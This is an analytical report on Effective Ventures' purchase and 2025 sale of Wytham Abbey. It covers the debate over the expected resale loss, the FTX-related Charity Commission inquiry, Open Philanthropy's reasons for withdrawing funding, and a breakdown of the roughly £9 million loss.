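Several defenders shared Zabel's view that EV would recover most of the £15 million. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million to use as a similar venue, expected the abbey to resell for $1–3 million less than its purchase price, a fall of between 5 and 15 per cent. A more cautious commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* expected EV to recover at least half its money even in the worst market, but it eventually recovered 40 per cent.

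Another person on the forum had warned at the time that luxury properties have fewer buyers than plain ones and that EV was putting a lot of its wealth into a single asset. Robert Jones, also on the forum, made the related point that property investors normally spread their money across many buildings, whereas EV's investment depended on one manor house.

Jones also questioned the way Open Philanthropy had counted the cost. It did not own the house, so in his view it should have treated the whole sum as a grant. Suppose the venue were a great success and EV kept it for ever. Nobody would then recover any of the £15 million, and the better the project did, the less relevant its resale value would be. Nanda suggested a compromise based on the chance that EV and Open Philanthropy would fall out before a sale, after which the proceeds would no longer replace Open Philanthropy's grants:

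expected cost = 0.9 × loss on resale + 0.1 × full price

With a 10 per cent chance of a break and a resale loss of £1.5 million, the formula gives about £2.85 million, nearly twice the loss on resale alone. Nanda chose the 10 per cent only as an illustration. The formula does not fully address Jones's point, because it still assumes that EV would sell the house if the two stayed on good terms.

Habryka's range also left out the opportunity cost of capital. One commenter on the forum post *Is Wytham Abbey really a bad purchase* imagined investing £15 million at 8 per cent a year for 23 years and hiring a venue for 50 days a year. By this calculation, the fund would end at about $82.7 million, while property might grow at only 2 to 5 per cent a year. These assumptions favour the fund, because 8 per cent is optimistic and the assumed rent of $1,760 a day is less than a third of Kulveit's college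 price. Even at 5 per cent, though, three years of lost returns would equal the top of Habryka's range.

### FTX and the Charity Commission

Bankman-Fried did not pay for Wytham Abbey, and no FTX money went into the purchase, but many people connected the house with FTX because news of it came so close to FTX's collapse. The Guardian's *Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for 15M* (2024) described Wytham as a retreat for believers in the movement and listed Bankman-Fried first among them, which could easily suggest that he had paid for it. FTX's foundation did pay for a different country house, the chateau at Hostačov in the Czech Republic that Kulveit's organisation sponsored, which may have added to the confusion.

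The timing of an official inquiry probably also added to the controversy. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV on 19 December 2022, thirteen days after the forum thread began. According to Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023), EV had itself reported FTX's bankruptcy as a serious incident, and the regulator saw no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that stage but was concerned about risks to the charity's assets.

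The Commission examined those risks, whether the trustees had met their duty to protect the charity's property, and how they governed the charity. Its concern about conflicts of interest related to FTX. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* reported that one EV trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Protos put FTX's donations at $26.8 million, but Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) put them at just over £3 million. The larger sum probably includes money for EV's American sister charity.

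The Charity Commission ended its inquiry in May 2024, satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve any conflicts of interest with FTX. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". It also quoted the Commission's remark that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", which implies that there had been problems to correct.

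These findings concern FTX and do not show whether the trustees were wise to accept the house or whether Zabel should have investigated the grant. EV's objects, as the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) sets them out, allow it to pursue any exclusively charitable purpose its trustees choose, so a conference venue could be lawful and still be poor value. But the objects specifically mention improving the efficiency and effectiveness of charities and their use of resources.

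## Why the funder withdrew and what the sale brought in

### The 2024 evaluation

Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy evaluated Wytham Abbey when the funder was deciding whether to keep paying for it. He recommended that it stop and that EV sell the house. His colleagues approved the recommendation, and EV's board decided in March 2024 to sell. Daniel later explained his reasoning publicly but gave no figures.

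He counted three benefits:

- The house saved rent for events that would otherwise have paid for another venue.
- It made some events possible that would not have happened without it, known as counterfactual events. Their organisers might have had no time to raise money for a venue, or no staff to find one and arrange the food.
- It may have made events better. Several people told him they liked the atmosphere, some groups could stay overnight or for longer, and the house staff learned from each event.

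Daniel first compared these benefits with the running costs, leaving out the money tied up in the building. He found that past running costs "clearly exceeded" what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits under the higher funding bar it had used since November 2022. Under the old bar, the benefits would comfortably have justified the costs.

This reversal suggests that saving rent was not the main benefit. A pound saved on rent is worth a pound to a funder whatever its bar. But if the bar doubles, the funder will pay only half as much for the same amount of good:

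willingness to pay = rent saved + (good done by extra and better events ÷ funding bar)

If the house saved £360,000 a year in rent (15 events at Kulveit's college price of £24,000) and its other benefits were worth £900,000 under the old bar, Open Philanthropy would have paid up to £1.26 million a year. That is well above the £964,251 that the venue cost to run in 2023–24. Doubling the bar would have cut the maximum to £810,000, well below the running cost. The £900,000 and the doubling are only illustrative, but a higher bar would have made much less difference if the house had mainly saved rent. In that case, it would have mattered only by reducing the number of events that anyone paid for.

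Daniel then asked whether the venue would do better in future. He saw reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, but not enough of either, and called this a much closer decision. One problem was that the number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which events the house suited. This weakens one of the original reasons for choosing Wytham, because EV had paid extra for common rooms that held more than 40 people, but the 27 bedrooms could sleep that many only if guests shared.

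Public relations also affected the forecast, because some organisations might avoid a venue with a bad reputation. Daniel ranked this among his ten most important considerations but not the top three. He gave more weight to the venue's record, the limits of the building and his assumptions about the value of different kinds of events.

Another funder might still have paid the running costs, so he also considered whether EV should keep its capital in the house. He compared the likely returns on property and shares, allowing for risk and the rent EV was forgoing. He concluded that holding the house cost EV more than any outside funder would realistically cover. Country-house prices fell over the next two years, which strengthens his case.

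### Berger's explanation and regret

Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive, gave the funder's official account in March 2024 in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on global catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of the field's future funding by more than half. Because good projects had one fewer large funder, Open Philanthropy could do more with each dollar, so it raised its bar for grants. The Wytham grant would no longer have met that bar, and Open Philanthropy used its agreed right to ask for a sale.

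Open Philanthropy stopped funding the house because it expected other projects to do more good with the same money. Berger still planned to roughly double the organization's spending on these risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

He did not think it a big problem that the grant had fallen below the new bar. He argued that a funder that never made grants like that when money was plentiful would have been spending too cautiously. But he regretted not objecting in 2021. He had judged that the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, so he thought it was not his place to stop it. He had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it.

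Berger cited cost-effectiveness as the reason for selling the house and reputation as the reason he wished he had opposed buying it. Readers who confused the two reasons could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy closed the venue to end the embarrassment.

### The dispute over the motive

Oliver Habryka, who ran a similar venue in California, drew that conclusion. He argued that the decision came from "a PR-management strategy" rather than a cost-benefit analysis, and that it would encourage any large enough online mob to attack other useful projects. Open Philanthropy staff had told him they now gave much more weight to reputation when making grants.

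Some forum members defended taking reputation into account, as critics of the purchase had in 2022. One guessed that some local organisers who had lost funding resented the "castle", and thought that having to defend it had probably hurt their morale and their work. An organiser of the 2023 ACS retreat was more sympathetic to Habryka. He suspected that publicity and taste had influenced the decision, since hardly anyone criticised groups for renting venues, even when renting cost more per person.

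Cotton-Barratt was consulted briefly before the decision and understood that it was based on a proper cost-benefit analysis. He thought reputation could influence decisions but should not drive them, and he did not believe it had driven this one.

Daniel's account is the best evidence because he did the analysis, and it contradicts Habryka's main claim. But Daniel conceded that if the venue had looked better value, he would have spent more time on the wider harm to its owner and the movement, which he guessed would have been a moderately strong reason against funding it. He also did not know whether Open Philanthropy's leaders, or Moskovitz and Tuna, would have approved a recommendation to continue. He probably spent less time looking for ways to rescue the project because he expected closer scrutiny.

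A poor result on cost was enough to end the funding, while a good one would have led to further questions about publicity. Reputation could therefore count against the house but was very unlikely to save it. Habryka was probably wrong about why the venue closed, but he had reason to doubt that a favourable analysis would have kept it open.

EV was in a weak position to refuse the request. Open Philanthropy provided £14.4 million of EV's £31.7 million income in 2023–24. Zabel remained a trustee until 28 March 2024, and Eli Rose, another Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board in February, according to Effective Ventures. The trustees had also decided in November 2023 to turn all of EV's projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity, so the house would have needed a new owner even if Open Philanthropy had kept funding it.

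### Closing before a buyer appeared

Habryka later clarified that his main objection was to closing the venue before EV had found a buyer. He argued that EV's money would be tied up in the building either way, so the venue might as well host events. Another commenter worried that bookings made many months ahead would deter buyers. Habryka replied that buyers of such houses normally expect to wait about six months to take possession.

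The accounts allow a rough test of his argument. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* records a transfer of £279,816 from central funds to cover the year's running costs at the empty house. EV does not seem to have spent it all. Excluding the fall in the building's value, spending from the Wytham fund was £338,253. About £150,000 of that was depreciation, so actual costs were about £188,000.

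Closing therefore saved between £684,000 and £776,000 compared with 2023–24, when the venue hosted about 20 events. The saving was £34,000 to £39,000 per event lost, which is towards the lower end of the rents Zabel considered normal but above Kulveit's college price. Staying open would have been defensible if the events were good, though EV would have had to keep staff in jobs that could end at any time. Habryka's narrower argument was much better than his accusation about motive.

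Cotton-Barratt thought the project had been improving and would have kept improving as its staff gained experience and the community grew. His best guess was that continuing to fund it might look unwise in 2026 but "quite wise-in-retrospect" by the early 2030s. He accepted that he could be wrong, and that rapid progress in AI made any such forecast harder.

Later events weaken his forecast, which depended on demand near Oxford growing. EV had chosen the location for the researchers nearby, but two of the best-known local institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have since closed. Other groups could have filled the house, but EV would have had to keep paying for an expensive old building while it waited for demand to grow.

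### Eighteen months on the market

The venue's funding ran out at the end of April 2024. EV put the house up for sale in May at £15 million, almost exactly what it had paid. Discount Property's *Wytham, Oxford, Oxfordshire, OX2 27 bed detached house for sale* shows a price cut to £12 million on 25 April 2025 and another to £5.95 million on 22 August. EV completed the sale on 11 November 2025 for £6 million.

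Effective Ventures said it had revised the final guide price on the advice of two estate agents, Savills and Knight Frank. In its accounts, it attributed the advice to "significant reductions in market sentiment" since 2022.

The market had weakened. Knight Frank's index of country homes worth more than £750,000 outside London fell by only 0.9 per cent in 2024, or 1.8 per cent for homes above £5 million, according to its *UK Prime Country House Index Q4 2024* (2025). Knight Frank's *Falling Prices Support Demand in the Country Market* (2025) then reported a faster decline of 5.4 per cent in the year to September 2025, and 6.7 per cent both for homes above £5 million and for manor houses and farmhouses. By the end of 2025, average prices were 13 per cent below their peak in the third quarter of 2022, according to Property Industry Eye's *Country house prices fall again in Q4 2025* (2026).

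A fall of 13 per cent would have reduced Wytham's value to about £13 million, a loss of roughly £2 million, so the general market explains little more than a fifth of what EV lost. Sellers also had to accept discounts, but Knight Frank's *Country market stirs into life as asking prices fall* (2025) put the average sale price in the second quarter of 2025 at 94 per cent of the initial asking price, while EV got 40 per cent of its own.

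An average for country homes is an imperfect guide to a 27-bedroom Grade I-listed house, and prices at the very top of the market may have fallen further. But while winding down, EV also sold Lakeside, a house it had used for accommodation in Oxford. It received £1.2 million, about 20 per cent less than the recorded cost of about £1.49 million. The much larger loss on Wytham probably had more to do with the house itself.

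EV had probably paid far too much. It was an unusual buyer in 2022, with a grant earmarked for the purchase and a particular need for large rooms near Oxford, and it paid almost the full asking price. To get its money back, it needed another buyer with equally unusual needs. Families and hotel companies would have considered the cost of the work still needed on the roof and heating. At £6 million, Wytham sold for about £220 per square foot, less than the £300 per square foot asked for the cheapest country house EV had turned down.

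### Whether EV should have waited

EV said that waiting for the market to improve would have meant speculating on future prices, and that it preferred to put its energy and resources into its charitable work. After news of the sale spread in early 2026, one forum member blamed the loss on a rush to escape bad publicity. Others replied that 18 months was hardly a rush and that waiting also had costs, and the critic later conceded that haste might not have cost EV anything.

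Each year of waiting would have cost EV between £188,000 and £280,000 in upkeep, plus about £300,000 in lost returns on £6 million at 5 per cent. To break even, EV would have needed the price to rise by 8 to 10 per cent a year, and country-house prices were falling. If £6 million was the best available offer, taking it was sensible.

It is less clear that EV found the best offer. Discount Property's price history shows no asking price between £12 million and £5.95 million, so EV did not publicly test whether anyone would pay £8 million or £9 million. The agents may have known from private conversations that nobody would. EV also kept its original asking price for almost a year, which added upkeep costs and left less time to try lower prices before the market weakened.

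The buyer's identity is not public. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) put the price at £5.95 million, although EV's accounts give £6 million. Zoopla's *27 bed detached house for sale* advertised the house as suitable for a family or for residential events. It listed the house and gardens as freehold and the parkland as leased until 2404. It is not yet clear which use the buyer has chosen. Planning Signal's *Wytham, Oxfordshire Planning Applications* lists applications in the village up to January 2026, but the latest for the Abbey dates from November 2023, when EV still ran the venue and wanted to remove a wall between two hallways.

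### What EV lost

EV paid £14,976,340 and received £6,000,000, so it lost £8,976,340, or 60 per cent, before selling fees. The accounts show a smaller impairment loss, which is a charge that reduces an asset's recorded value to what its owner can recover from it. The difference arises mainly because EV had already charged three years of depreciation:

| | £ |
|---|---|
| Recorded cost of the house | 15,046,455 |
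| Depreciation to June 2025 | −452,656 |
| Book value before impairment | 14,593,799 |
| Impairment loss | −8,593,799 |
| **Value after impairment** | **6,000,000** |

The impairment appears elsewhere in the accounts as £8,593,798, a £1 difference due to rounding. The recorded cost is about £70,000 more than the purchase price, probably because EV included some improvements.

The whole project cost more than the fall in the building's value. The next table adds running costs, excluding depreciation, and assumes that each of the roughly 50 events would otherwise have cost £50,000 in rent. The figure for July to November 2025 is an estimate based on the previous year's lower upkeep costs.

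| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Loss on the building, including improvements | 9.05 |
| Repairs and running costs to June 2024 | 3.18 |
| Empty house, 2024–25 | 0.19 |
| Empty house, July–November 2025 | 0.07 |
| Rent saved | −2.50 |
| **Net cost** | **9.99** |

On these assumptions, EV spent about £200,000 more per event than renting would have cost. At Kulveit's college price, the rent saved falls to £1.2 million and the net cost rises to about £11.3 million. Neither figure includes the opportunity cost of capital, which would add about £2.7 million at 5 per cent a year.

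Zabel's team had expected a net cost in the low millions of dollars. At the exchange rate of the original grants, the building alone lost about $12 million, four times the top of Habryka's range. When EV announced the closure in 2024, one forum member still put the venture's total cost, apart from any harm to its reputation, at $1 million to $4 million. Zabel's team misjudged what this particular house would fetch. If its price had followed the general market, the loss on the building would have been about $2.6 million and the team's estimate would have been roughly right.

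Daniel called the project "basically a tragic story" of a well-run venue that fell below the funding bar because of events nobody involved could control. EV quoted this explanation with approval when it announced the sale. The explanation fairly describes why Open Philanthropy withdrew, but it does not excuse most of the financial loss. Open Philanthropy's staff had worried in 2021 that the purchase was moving too fast for a proper check of the building's condition and value, and they could have insisted on one.

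### Where the money went

EV first said that the proceeds, after selling costs, would go to high-impact charities. On 3 May 2024 it added a note saying that some would pay for its own general costs, and the note's author said he considered EV a high-impact charity. Berger's statement also changed. In the version that forum members quoted in 2024, he promised the money to other valuable projects at EV, while the current version also mentions EV's operating costs.

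Effective Ventures has not published how it divided the £6 million, but it clearly needed some of the money itself. In June 2024 its free reserves, the unrestricted money not tied up in buildings or set aside for a purpose, were £1.3 million below zero. The trustees called the deficit temporary because they had property to sell. A year later free reserves were £62,563, compared with £4.4 million spent from the general fund during the year.

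By then most of EV's large projects, including 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and GovAI, had become independent. The trustees expect to finish separating the rest and to close the charity in 2026 or later.
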